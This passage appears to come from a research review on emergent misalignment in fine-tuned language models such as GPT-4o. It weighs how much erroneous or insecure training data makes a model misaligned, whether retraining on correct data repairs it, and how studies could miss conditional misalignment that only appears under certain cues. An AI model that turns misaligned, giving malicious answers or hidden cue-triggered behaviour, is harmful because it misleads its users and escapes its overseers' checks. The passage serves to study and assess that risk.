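It also seems to take a lot of bad data to damage a model's work in its own field, at least for GPT-4o. The levels in the GPT-4o experiment are higher than nearly every per-answer error rate in real sources. Most developers also mix sources, which lowers the overall rate further. If a model becomes misaligned, correct data can usually repair most of the damage, even if the data comes from another field.

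This case depends heavily on two studies of human text, and both have gaps. Wang and colleagues' limit on incoherence may have hidden a slower effect, and the documents Vetter and colleagues used were not mistakes. Both teams tested for misalignment with ordinary questions, without the cues that revealed it in the mixtures with insecure code, so they could have missed conditional misalignment.

The evidence on repair has a similar gap. After Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on correct health advice, it gave almost no malicious answers, but it still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code.
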